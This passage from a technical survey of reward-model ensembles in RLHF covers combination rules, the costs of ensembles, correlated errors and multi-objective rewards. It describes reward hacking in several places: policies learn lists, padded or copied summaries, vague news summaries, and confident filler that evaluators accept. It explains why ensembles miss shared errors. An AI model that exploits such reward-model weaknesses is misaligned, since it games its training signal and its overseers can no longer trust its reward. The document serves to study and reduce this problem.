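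Contrastive rewards also remove a reward model's offset, because they subtract the model's mean score for the SFT model's responses from each of its scores. Suppose the SFT model gives A 80% of the time and B 20%. Model 1's mean is then 2.6 without the offset and −2.4 with it, and in both cases its contrastive rewards are −0.6 for A and 2.4 for B. After the same subtraction for all five models, A again wins under both rules, with −0.60 against −0.88 for B under the minimum and −0.16 against −0.50 under the variance rule.

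So a subtraction that has no effect on the best policy with one reward model can have a large effect with several. After the subtraction, disagreement between the models is the difference in how much they score a response above a typical SFT response. Their scores tend to be closer for responses near that baseline, so the conservative rules favour the SFT model's usual behaviour slightly more.

Coste and colleagues don't describe any centring. Their models started from the same fine-tuned network and were trained on the same data, which may have kept the offsets similar. If the offsets did differ, conservative rules can probably work better than these experiments suggest.

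A third method subtracts a running mean but doesn't solve this problem. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) penalises the standard deviation of the members' scores after subtracting its running mean over all earlier responses. The mean is subtracted because the members' scores have different scales. But it is one number for the whole ensemble, so at any moment subtracting it shifts every response's reward equally. In the example with the offset, the standard deviation is 2.0 for A and 1.3 for B, so A still has the larger penalty after the same number is subtracted from both.

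### What an ensemble costs

PPO already keeps four networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the critic and the reward model. An ensemble of five reward models raises that to eight. An ensemble also takes longer to train and run. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, measured both times for reward models with 1.1 billion parameters. One model took about an hour to train and 0.38 seconds to score a batch of 32 responses. Four models took four hours and 1.54 seconds. At those speeds, scoring a million responses takes 3.3 hours with one model and 13.4 hours with four. Separate processors could run the four models at the same time, but the total computation would be the same.

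The alternatives save different resources. The table compares them for an ensemble of five reward models based on a 7-billion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter. The figure for LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, assumes that 1.25% of parameters are trained, the share Zhai and colleagues used for a model of this size.

| Form | Memory for weights | Full passes per response | Separate scores? |
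|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 70 GB | 5 | Yes |
| Several heads on one backbone | 14 GB | 1 | Yes |
| LoRA adapters | 14.2 GB | 5 | Yes |
| Averaged weights | 14 GB | 1 | No |
| Merged mixture of experts | 14 GB | 1 | No |

### Several heads on one backbone

A reward model is a large network, the backbone, followed by a linear layer, the head, that turns the backbone's final output into a score. The ensemble with the fewest parameters has several heads on one backbone. If the backbone has M parameters and each head has L, k separate models need k(M + L) parameters, while k heads on one backbone need M + kL (*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, 2024). In a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose backbone outputs 2,048 numbers, each extra head adds about 2,000 parameters.

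In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tested a reward model with three heads on a shared backbone, using the lowest of the three scores as the reward. The policy and the backbone were both OPT models with 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model had 6.7 billion. They trained the backbone together with the heads, then ran PPO on Alpaca instructions for 15 epochs with three random seeds. With a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. The three-headed model prevented most of that fall and reached a gold score similar to the one achieved with three separate models. It needed one epoch of reward-model training, compared with three for each separate model.

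The benchmark may have been slightly weak. Ahmed and colleagues used three members because they read earlier work as showing no gain from a fourth or fifth, but Coste and colleagues found a noticeable gain from a fourth. Ahmed and colleagues also suggest that more heads could add more noise than useful diversity.

Surprisingly, heads on the same backbone can disagree usefully. If the backbone were frozen, training a head would be logistic regression. With a small penalty on large weights, this has only one best solution, so enough training would make all the heads identical. In practice training stops earlier, so the heads agree on features that the preference data cover well but keep some of their random starting values for features that rarely vary in the data. Their disagreement can therefore help detect unusual responses, but not errors in the backbone's features. Ahmed and colleagues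 acknowledge earlier evidence against the design from Gleave and Irving, who found that disagreement between heads on a shared backbone was only weakly related to the reward model's errors on summaries.

### LoRA adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a d × d weight matrix W, the correction is a product BA, where B is d × r and A is r × d. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, W has 16.8 million parameters and the correction has about 66,000, or 0.4% as many. An ensemble can keep one copy of W and give each member its own A and B.

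Each member's correction changes the calculation inside the backbone, so adapters can produce different features from the same response, whereas separate heads can only weigh the same features differently. But the backbone has to process each response once per member, so adapters save memory but little scoring time. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* first fine-tunes the shared backbone on part of the preference data and then trains a separate adapter and head for each member. According to Fu and Xue's summary, it found that LoRA ensembles counter reward hacking better than linear heads do.

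Zhai and colleagues found that five ordinary adapters were too similar to measure uncertainty well. As PPO moved the policy away from the SFT model, the adapters' disagreement rose quickly until the KL reached about 50. After that, it barely distinguished good responses from those of an overoptimised policy. To make the adapters differ more, they stacked the adapters' A matrices into one large matrix and added a training term that rewarded a high nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) relative to the matrix's overall size. For two adapters that each have a single row of length 1, this ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and 1.41 if they are perpendicular. With this term, disagreement rose gradually throughout PPO training.

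The term makes the adapters use different features, but doesn't guarantee that they make different errors. Their disagreement is also harder to interpret than that of separately trained models. In the training loss that Zhai and colleagues give, only the mean score has to match the recorded preferences. If one adapter scores the chosen response 3 points above the rejected one and another scores it 1 point below, they fit as well as two adapters that both score it 1 point above. Some of the measured disagreement could therefore come from how the adapters split the mean rather than from uncertainty about the response.

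On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the diverse adapters predicted 72.0% of preferences correctly, compared with 71.0% for ordinary adapters and 68.5% for one fully trained Llama2-7B model. On summaries, both kinds of adapters scored 69.7% and the single model scored 69.4%. Zhai and colleagues also report slightly better calibration, but every calibration error in their table is between 0.48 and 0.515, which is implausibly bad for models that are right about 70% of the time. Their formula appears to group pairs by the signed difference in score, which puts correct and incorrect predictions in separate groups and tends to give values near 0.5 however good the model is.

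The results for trained policies are more useful. For summaries, the researchers relabelled the preference data with a 6-billion-parameter gold model and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter policy with four seeds. Optimising the ensemble's mean score still caused significant overoptimisation. Penalising the standard deviation of the ensemble's scores eliminated it and raised the gold score, although the proxy score was lower. The full method also beat ordinary RLHF with a single reward model on both summaries and helpfulness. However, the helpfulness test used a 3-billion-parameter gold model to check 7-billion-parameter reward models. The researchers chose the smaller model because it had been trained on more preference data.

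Zhai and colleagues justify the uncertainty penalty by arguing that the KL penalty is weak on rare, low-quality responses. If the policy gives a response half the probability that the SFT model does, the log-ratio is −0.69, and with β = 0.1 the penalty becomes a bonus of 0.07. The KL term then does nothing to offset a reward model that overrates the response. This changes once the policy makes the response more likely than it was under the SFT model, because the log-ratio turns positive. The uncertainty penalty applies from the first sample, but they acknowledge that it can also discourage good responses that are merely unfamiliar.

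### Averaging the reward models' weights

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained network and average their weights, rather than their scores, to get one model. Training takes as many resources as for a full ensemble, but scoring takes no more than with a single model.

Averaging the weights of two neural networks doesn't generally work. For example, a network that multiplies its input by w and then by v multiplies it by 4 overall if w = v = 2, and also if w = v = −2. Averaging these two sets of weights gives w = v = 0, and a network that always outputs 0. Averaging does work if the two networks' weights are close together. With weights (2, 2) and (2.2, 1.9), the outputs for an input of 1 are 4 and 4.18, and the averaged weights give 2.1 × 1.95 = 4.095, almost exactly the mean of the two outputs.

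*WARM* relies on the observation that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network are usually linearly mode connected, which means that performance doesn't collapse anywhere along a straight line between their weights. When the models' weights are close enough, averaging them approximately averages the models' scores. For the heads of a multi-head model, averaging the weights averages the scores exactly, because each score is a linear function of the head's weights.

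The merged model produces one score per response, so it gives no measure of disagreement, and developers can't apply the minimum or variance rule to it. In the earlier example, a successful merge would give A about 2.0 and B about 2.5, so B would win, as under the mean. Different offsets do little harm, because averaging the models' weights roughly averages their offsets too, and a single offset cancels when responses are compared.

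On a summarisation task, Ramé and colleagues found that a policy trained with a weight-averaged reward model had a 79.4% win rate against one trained with a single reward model. That is strong evidence that averaging is better than using one model, but it doesn't show that averaging weights is better than averaging scores. In Fu, Zhao and colleagues' comparison, weight averaging finished ten points behind PAR. Other researchers average the weights of policies for a different purpose, which comes up again with the KL anchor.

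### Merging a mixture of experts

Fu and Xue build the variety into one reward model by training several copies of its feed-forward layers, and they merge the copies afterwards. These layers hold most of a language model's parameters. In a mixture of experts, each of these layers has several versions, called experts, and a small router chooses which of them process each token. Fu and Xue make eight copies of each layer they convert. One copy is always active and has a weight of 0.75. The router chooses two, four or six of the other seven, and the chosen copies share the remaining 0.25.

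After training on preference data, Fu and Xue replace the eight experts with their weighted average. They fix the always-active expert's weight at 0.75 and learn the other seven weights from 1,000 preference pairs. Learning these weights probably changes very little. They start equal, at 0.25/7 ≈ 0.036 each, and come from a softmax over seven adjustable numbers. Training lasts at most 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, so if Fu and Xue used the same optimiser as elsewhere, each number can move by only about 0.02. The largest of the seven weights would then be at most about 4% above the smallest.

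The merged model took about two hours to train, half the time needed for four separate models, and scored responses as fast as a single model. Without merging, the mixture was 2.4 times slower. In PPO runs with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the versions trained with four or six routed experts generally reached higher gold scores than ensembles of four models under any of the three rules and a WARM model made from three. They didn't eliminate overoptimisation. With six routed experts, the merged model's gold score peaked and then declined, while the unmerged version's generally kept rising.

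Fu and Xue also asked GPT-4.1 nano to compare the policies' answers. These are the adjusted win rates of the six-expert version:

| Opponent | Win | Tie | Loss | Adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 36.4% | 34.3% | 29.3% | 53.6% |
| Single reward model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% | 57.6% |
| Ensemble, mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% | 52.2% |
| Ensemble, variance rule | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% | 55.1% |
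| Ensemble, minimum | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% | 58.4% |

The advantage over the mean is small. If the test used all 805 prompts in AlpacaFarm's evaluation set, the margin of error is about 2 points. The version with four routed experts lost to the mean, with an adjusted win rate of 47.4%.

Some of the single reward models also scored below chance. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the single model on the 1.1-billion-parameter base chose the preferred response 44.6% of the time. On harmlessness, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 38.6%. It is hard to see how four seeds of a model that scores 44.6% could average to the 55.0% that Fu and Xue report for the mean ensemble, unless the seeds varied far more than the reported error of 0.2 points suggests. The best merged model on the 1.1-billion-parameter base reached 57.6%, but beating a baseline that is worse than chance is weak evidence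 for the merging method. On the Qwen base, where the single model scored 65.8% on helpfulness, the best merged model was only slightly better, at 67.2%.

In the table, the merged model beat the minimum by the widest margin and the mean by the narrowest, which suggests that the mean was the best of the three combination rules and the minimum the worst. Coste and colleagues found the opposite under PPO. They used labels from a gold model that also judged the result, as did Zhai and colleagues in the summarisation test. Fu and Xue used human preferences. So did Eisenstein and colleagues, who also found little benefit from conservative rules. The experiments differ in many other ways, but the minimum and the variance rule have so far beaten a plain mean mainly with synthetic labels.

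## Why ensembles fail when their members share errors

Neither the mean nor a conservative rule can remove an error that all the reward models make. The models in most ensembles start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same preference data, so they share many errors.

### How correlation limits averaging

Suppose each of k reward models has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The variance of the mean error is the sum of k variances and k(k−1) covariances, divided by k²:

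(k·s² + k(k−1)·ρ·s²)/k² = s²·(ρ + (1−ρ)/k)

If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and averaging five models leaves a variance of 0.2s². If ρ is 0.5, five models leave 0.6s², ten leave 0.55s², and the variance stays above 0.5s² however many models are added. Dividing s² by the remaining variance gives the equivalent number of independent models, which is k/(1 + (k−1)ρ) for an ensemble of k models. At ρ = 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and adding more models can never raise that number above 2.

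In the earlier best-of-n example, five independent models gained 29% more true quality than one. With an error correlation of ρ = 0.5, the advantage falls to 12%, and even an unlimited number of models gains only 15%.

The formula applies to errors that differ between responses to the same prompt, since an error that shifts all their rewards equally doesn't change which response scores highest.

### Why the minimum and the variance rule miss a shared error

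Model i's score is q + c + u_i, where q is the response's true quality, c is the error all the models share, and u_i is the model's own error. The mean score is q + c plus the mean of the u_i, and the minimum is q + c plus the lowest u_i. The variance depends only on the u_i, because adding c to every score doesn't change their spread. So c raises the combined reward by its full amount whether the ensemble uses the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a variance penalty.

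In the table, A is the response from the earlier example that the five models agreed on. C is a padded answer that all five overrate by about 2 points. D is an excellent but unusual answer that they rate correctly on average but disagree about. The variance rule again uses λ_u = 0.5.

| | True quality | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.998 |
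| C | 1.0 | 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.998 |
| D | 3.5 | 5.5, 1.5, 3.0, 4.0, 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.65 |

C beats A under every rule. The mean correctly ranks D first, but both conservative rules rank C first, although C is the worst of the three. Conservative rules discourage the policy from exploiting errors that only some models make, so exploiting shared errors can become the easiest way to gain reward.

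### Reward models that agree until optimisation begins

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how similar reward models are when their training diverges at different points. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, using different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering the prompts in Anthropic's helpfulness data, and writing news summaries that are consistent with the article.

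The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out preference data. The 3-billion-parameter ones predicted 71.4% of preferences between Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. The models' scores differed much more on responses selected for a high score. When one model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points above an average summary. Models with the same pretraining but a different fine-tuning seed scored that choice 1.96 points above average, and models with different pretraining scored it 1.68 points above. Two models with different pretraining picked the same summary only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two models with the same pretraining.

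These gains give a rough measure of how much averaging can achieve. If the models' scores are approximately normal with equal variance, the correlation between two models' scores on the same prompt is about 0.89 (1.96/2.21) when only the fine-tuning seed differs and 0.76 (1.68/2.21) when the pretraining seed differs too. An ensemble can therefore average away only about 11% of the score variance in the first case and 24% in the second. The remaining 76% combines the true quality of the summaries with the errors that all the models share, and the two can't be separated using the scores alone.

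As the estimate suggests, ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did better. The table gives win rates against the SFT model when the best of 64 summaries or 32 helpful answers was chosen by its mean score from five reward models. A larger reward model, T5-XXL with 11 billion parameters, evaluated the results.

| Task and reward model size | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
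|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770M | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, 3B | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, 220M | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness, 770M | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness, 3B | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

A single larger model usually beat an ensemble of smaller ones. On summaries, one 770-million-parameter model won 79.2% of comparisons, while an ensemble of five 220-million-parameter models with different pretraining won 72.1%.

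PPO put more optimization pressure on the ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues trained the policy for 20,000 steps at each value of β, roughly to convergence, so that slow early progress couldn't be mistaken for robustness. The next table shows the average T5-XXL score on Reddit summaries, again using the mean rule.

| Reward model size | β | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
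|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220M | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220M | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770M | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770M | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3B | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 3B | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

Lowering β from 0.03 to 0.01 made the summaries worse in every run with the smallest reward models, so all of those policies were overoptimised. With the middle size, only the ensemble whose members had different pretraining seeds kept improving. With the largest, every version improved, and the two kinds of ensemble performed equally well.

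That last result depends on the judge, T5-XXL, which was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles and so probably makes some of the same errors. When the researchers instead used PaLM 2, which hadn't been trained on those preferences, to compare responses from policies trained with the largest reward models, they found more reward hacking, and win rates fell as KL grew. Researchers who use a judge trained on the same data as the ensemble can therefore miss the errors its members share.

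The same problem may help explain why conservative rules did so well for Coste and colleagues. Their gold model both labelled the training data and judged the results, so a systematic bias in its labels couldn't count as an error. Their proxies could still share errors from a common network or from the same random label flips, but not errors from people's judgements.

### Hacks that survived the ensemble

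Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that the policies had picked up during PPO, using 770-million-parameter reward models and ensembles with different pretraining seeds. They found five:

- Helpful answers turned into lists. About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data were lists. The share rose to about 50% for the policies trained on three of the individual reward models, and for the policy trained on the ensemble.
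- Reddit summaries became twice as long under the ensemble. Labellers had preferred slightly longer summaries, but nothing close to that length.
- Reddit summaries copied more from the post. The longest stretch of copied text also doubled.
- News summaries became shorter, under every reward model and the ensemble.
- News summaries contained fewer numbers, again under every reward model and the ensemble.

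Reward models can share an error even when their training data has no flaws, as happened with the news summaries. The reward for this task measured only whether the article supported the summary, and a short, vague summary makes few claims that could be wrong. All the models could learn to favor such summaries from correct labels. Ensembles helped little on this task, and changing the pretraining seed made little difference.

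The evidence on lists is less clear. The policies trained on the other two reward models didn't reach 50%, and the researchers plotted only the mean for the ensemble. High scores from three of the five models can dominate a mean, so using the minimum might have limited the policy's use of lists if the other two really scored lists lower. The length and copying results are better examples of errors that no combination rule would catch, since the policies trained on the individual members all changed in the same direction.

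Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but underestimate it far from those examples. Suppose all the models learned that a 30-word summary is slightly better than a 25-word one. Every model might extend that trend to 60-word summaries, and their scores would then agree even though the training data include no summaries of that length.

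### A convergence theorem and its assumptions

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging reward models can remove the effect of their errors as the number of models, k, grows. The best policy for the averaged score may earn less true reward than the best policy for the true reward, but this gap shrinks to zero at least as fast as 1/√k. The theorem assumes that the models are drawn independently from one distribution, that their scores equal the true reward on average, and that all rewards are bounded.

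The proof first bounds the loss in true reward by a constant times the root-mean-square error of the averaged score, measured on the reference model's responses. It then uses the fact that averaging k independent errors with mean zero divides their root-mean-square size by √k. This second step fails when the errors are correlated. With ρ = 0.5, five models still have 77% of a single model's root-mean-square error, compared with 45% if their errors were independent. Adding more models never brings the figure below 71%.

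Reward models trained on the same preference data can't easily have errors that are both independent and free of systematic bias. Suppose the models differ only in their random seeds. Given the data, their training runs are independent, but each run tends to learn the same errors from biased labels or gaps in coverage. Adding models therefore brings the ensemble's average closer to what a typical run learns rather than to the true reward. If we instead measure errors from the true reward, the shared bias appears as a correlation between the models' errors. Training each model on new comparisons would remove some of the dependence, but if labellers like long answers, every new dataset would carry that bias. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that they assume no systematic bias and leave biased rewards to future work.

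Their appendix describes one way preference data can fail to rule out a large error. Suppose labellers compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers, and refusals only with other refusals. Adding 1 to the score of every helpful answer and subtracting 1 from every refusal leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. But both kinds of response belong to the same prompt, so this shift doesn't cancel when the policy is trained. At β = 1, it multiplies the odds of a helpful answer over a refusal by e², or about 7.4. The data don't determine the gap between the two groups' scores, so it probably depends strongly on each reward model's starting network. Reward models that start from the same network could easily make the same mistake.

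Even when its assumptions hold, the theorem gives a rate but no useful guarantee for a small ensemble. For rewards between −1 and 1, the constant in the proof can be as large as e^(2/β)/β, which is about 5 billion at β = 0.1. If the true reward and the models' errors both have standard deviations of 0.5, the theorem's upper bound on the loss exceeds the largest possible loss unless the ensemble has more than 10¹⁷ members. Real ensembles can do far better than this bound, but the theorem doesn't show that five models are enough.

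### What disagreement can reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, allow errors to be correlated from the start. They divide the models' errors into a part that all of them share, which survives averaging, and a part that differs between them, which produces disagreement. If each model's error has variance s² and the models have the same offset on each prompt, the average variance of their scores for a response is s²(1−ρ)(k−1)/k. Adding the variance that remains in the mean gives exactly s², so for models of a given accuracy, less disagreement means more remaining error. With five models and s² = 1:

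| Correlation of errors | Error variance left in the mean | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

Five inaccurate reward models that make almost the same errors could produce a disagreement of only 0.08, which a developer might mistake for near certainty.

No calculation on the scores alone can detect an error that every model shares. If we raise the true quality of a response by h and lower every model's error on it by h, all the scores stay the same. A response that gets 3.0 from every model could have a true quality of 3.0, or it could have a true quality of 1.0 and be overrated by 2.0. Afrin and Shihab conclude that detecting a shared error requires evidence from outside the ensemble, or extra assumptions about how the errors arise.

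When best-of-n picks the response with the highest mean score, the expected overstatement of its quality is at most √(2v·log n), where v is the variance left in the mean error, apart from any offset for the prompt. The expected loss of true quality, compared with the best of the n responses, is at most twice that. If each model's error has variance s² and the errors have pairwise correlation ρ = 0.5, five models have v = 0.6s². Choosing the best of 64 responses with this ensemble then has the same bound as choosing the best of 64^0.6, or about 12, with a single model. If the errors were independent, the equivalent would be 64^0.2, or between 2 and 3. Correlation therefore removes most of the extra search that an ensemble would otherwise allow under the same bound.

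These results hold for any correlation, so they suit reward models trained on the same data better than the convergence theorem does. They assume instead that the scores are on a common scale, that the errors average zero over the responses being searched, and that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. These assumptions are reasonable for best-of-n sampling from a fixed model, but harder to justify for PPO, where the policy changes in response to the scores. Afrin and Shihab extend the limits to adaptive search only if the errors still average zero given everything the search has already found, and they note that this condition can fail when the policy and scores develop together. It fails in overoptimisation, because the policy moves towards responses that the models overrate.

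Afrin and Shihab measured how correlated errors are among real reward models from the DeBERTa, Gemma and Mistral families, using a separate Llama-based reward model as the reference. On responses from each of two small generators, four models, including two from the DeBERTa family, were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which implies an average error correlation of 0.52 to 0.56.

Measuring errors against the Llama model could overstate their correlation, because any error in the Llama model enters all four measured errors and looks like one they share. Suppose the four models had independent errors with variance 1, and the Llama model's error also had variance 1. Each measured error would then have variance 2, and each pair would have covariance 1. The four would appear to be worth 1.6 independent models even though they shared no errors. Afrin and Shihab point out this problem and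 show how two independent reference scores would fix it, but the two learned reference scores they compared had a correlation of −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

One test used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 problems, and five reward models scored them. Choosing the solution with the highest mean score gave a correct answer for 12 problems. Using the minimum score, or a rule that penalised disagreement, gave 13 each, and the single model that had looked best beforehand gave 9. A perfect selector would have reached 44. The ensemble beat the average single model by a small but detectable 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), but the minimum and the disagreement penalty had no detectable advantage over the mean. The reward models mostly couldn't recognise correct solutions, and combining them couldn't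 fix that.

### Four evaluators and the same collapse

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) shows what can happen when models from different developers share a weakness and training continues for a long time. The method uses no human preferences. The policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, generates a solution to a GSM8K problem, and an evaluator receives the solution with the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the evaluator assigns to "Yes".

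At first, with the policy evaluating its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training on the known answers. In much longer runs, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to write confident filler, such as claims that its answer was the only logical conclusion, and to repeat the final answer many times. Rentschler and Roberts liken this weakness in the evaluator to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever statement they are given.

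They then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The policy had found reasoning patterns that most evaluators accepted.

Their averaging rule was already fairly conservative because it takes the mean of the log-probabilities, so one low probability greatly reduces the reward. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 31%. A policy could therefore gain much more by getting a high probability from all four evaluators than from only three.

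The experiment differs from ordinary RLHF in ways that make hacking easier. The evaluators are general language models not trained to judge solutions, one of them is the policy itself, which changes during training, and the training loss has no KL penalty. The result shows that using models from several developers doesn't guarantee protection, but not how quickly reward models trained on preferences would fail.

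A small amount of outside information helped much more than extra evaluators. Rentschler and Roberts returned to a single self-evaluating model and put the correct answer in some of the evaluation prompts. Accuracy remained stable when 10% of the prompts included the answer, and declined only slightly when 1% did. This may have been enough because the reward is the logarithm of the probability of "Yes". When the evaluator can see that an answer is wrong, it might give "Yes" a probability of 0.001, for a reward of −6.9. Persuasive filler that raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.99 on another problem gains only 0.1, so one checked problem can outweigh the gains from dozens of unchecked ones.

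### Which kinds of diversity have helped

Varying the fine-tuning seed is the easiest way to diversify an ensemble, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that it usually adds the least diversity. Separate heads and LoRA adapters have the same limitation because they share a backbone. Even the diversity term that Zhai and colleagues use can't add knowledge that the backbone lacks.

Splitting or resampling the preference data has given mixed results. Eisenstein and colleagues recount that Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate halves of their data, optimised a policy against one and checked it with the other. The scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point, so the second model detected some errors. But both models came from the same pretraining data, so the check may have missed errors they shared. Gleave and Irving trained each ensemble member on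 a different resample of the data. Afrin and Shihab report that when Gleave and Irving used the members' disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label next, it worked no better than choosing at random.

Using different pretraining seeds has the best direct evidence behind it, because the comparison changed little else. However, every ensemble member then needs its own pretraining run. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models for others to use, but the largest has only 3 billion parameters. Their models also shared an architecture and a source of pretraining text, so the experiments don't show how much more diversity changing those would add.

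Using different model families takes much less compute, since developers have already pretrained them. Afrin and Shihab measured error correlations of 0.72 to 0.83 between pairs of DeBERTa models, well above the 0.52 to 0.56 for the mixed group of four. This suggests that mixing families helps, but they tested no pairs from different families and draw no conclusion about it. They also cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading language models from seven families, acting as judges, were worth only about two independent votes, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44. Kim and colleagues (2025), whom they also cite, found substantial dependence between the errors of more than 350 language models, including models from different providers.

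Known answers and exact checks provide information that no combination of similar models can, but they exist mainly for tasks like mathematics and programming. For open-ended answers, Eisenstein and colleagues suggest measuring uncertainty by how far a response is from the preference data. This could flag a 60-word summary as unfamiliar even when every reward model scores it highly, but it would also penalise unusual good answers.

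## Combining rewards for different goals

A helpfulness model and a harmlessness model can score the same response differently and both be accurate, whereas different scores within a reward model ensemble mean that some are wrong, because its members all estimate the same quantity. If a detailed answer to a dangerous question scores 4 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, more training data won't bring the scores together, because the gap reflects a real trade-off between the two goals.

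The rules for ensembles can therefore rank responses badly here. With λ_u = 0.5, the variance rule would give the detailed answer 1.5 − 0.5 × 6.25 ≈ −1.6, below the −1 it would give a useless response that scores −1 on both goals. The detailed answer is no worse on harmlessness and much better on helpfulness, but the rule treats the difference between its two scores as uncertainty.

### How one goal pays for another

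Developers usually combine different goals with a weighted sum:

w·r_help + (1−w)·r_harm

With w = 0.5, three extra points on helpfulness make up for three lost on harmlessness, however bad the harmlessness score already is. Wang and colleagues use two example responses to illustrate the problem. One beats the reference response 90% of the time on both goals, and the other beats it 45% of the time on the first goal and 99% on the second.

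| | Balanced response | Lopsided response |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of beating the reference, goal 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Chance of beating the reference, goal 2 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Score above the reference, goal 1 | 2.20 | −0.20 |
| Score above the reference, goal 2 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| Sum of raw scores | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| Sum of log-sigmoid rewards | −0.21 | −0.81 |

The two responses have equal raw sums, so training on those sums at β = 1 leaves the odds between the responses the same as in the SFT model. Their log-sigmoid rewards differ by 0.60, so training on those instead multiplies the odds of the balanced response by e^0.60, or about 1.8.

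Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. With a weight of 0.6 on goal 1, the balanced response beats the lopsided one, 2.20 to 1.72. But a third response with the opposite strengths (0.99 on goal 1 and 0.45 on goal 2) then scores 2.68 and beats both. The scores of the two lopsided responses average 2.20 at any weight, the same as the balanced response's score, so at least one of them always matches or beats it.

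The log-sigmoid avoids this problem because its slope falls as the response's score on a goal rises. For the lopsided response, the slope is 0.55 on goal 1 and 0.01 on goal 2, so a small improvement on the weak goal raises the combined reward 55 times as much as the same improvement on the strong one.

### The probability of being good on every goal

The derivation of the log-sigmoid reward extends to several goals. Wang and colleagues now count a response as good only if it beats the reference on every goal, so the matching reward is log P(good on goal 1 and goal 2). If the two judgements are independent given the prompt and response, the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add:

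u(x,y) = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + log σ(r₂ − r₂,ref)

The balanced response is good on both goals with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the lopsided one with probability 0.45 × 0.99 ≈ 0.45.

The formula assumes only that, for any given response, whether a person finds it helpful is independent of whether they find it harmless. Across responses, the more helpful ones can still tend to be more harmful. The independence assumption could easily fail, for instance if labellers who like an answer's tone rate it well on everything.

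In the example, dependence between the two judgements would hardly matter. The probability that both are favourable is at most the smaller of the two individual probabilities and at least their sum minus 1. It is therefore between 0.80 and 0.90 for the balanced response and between 0.44 and 0.45 for the lopsided one, so the balanced response leads by a factor of 1.8 to 2.0 in every case.

The assumption matters more for mediocre responses. If one response has probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and another has 0.3 and 0.95, multiplying gives 0.25 and 0.285, so the second wins. But if the same people approve of a response on both goals wherever possible, the true probabilities of approval on both goals are 0.5 and 0.3, and the first should win. In that extreme case, the correct reward is the logarithm of the smaller probability, which ranks responses in the same order as the minimum rule applied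 to centred scores. The sum also counts a goal twice if two reward models measure nearly the same thing, such as politeness and friendliness.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness together

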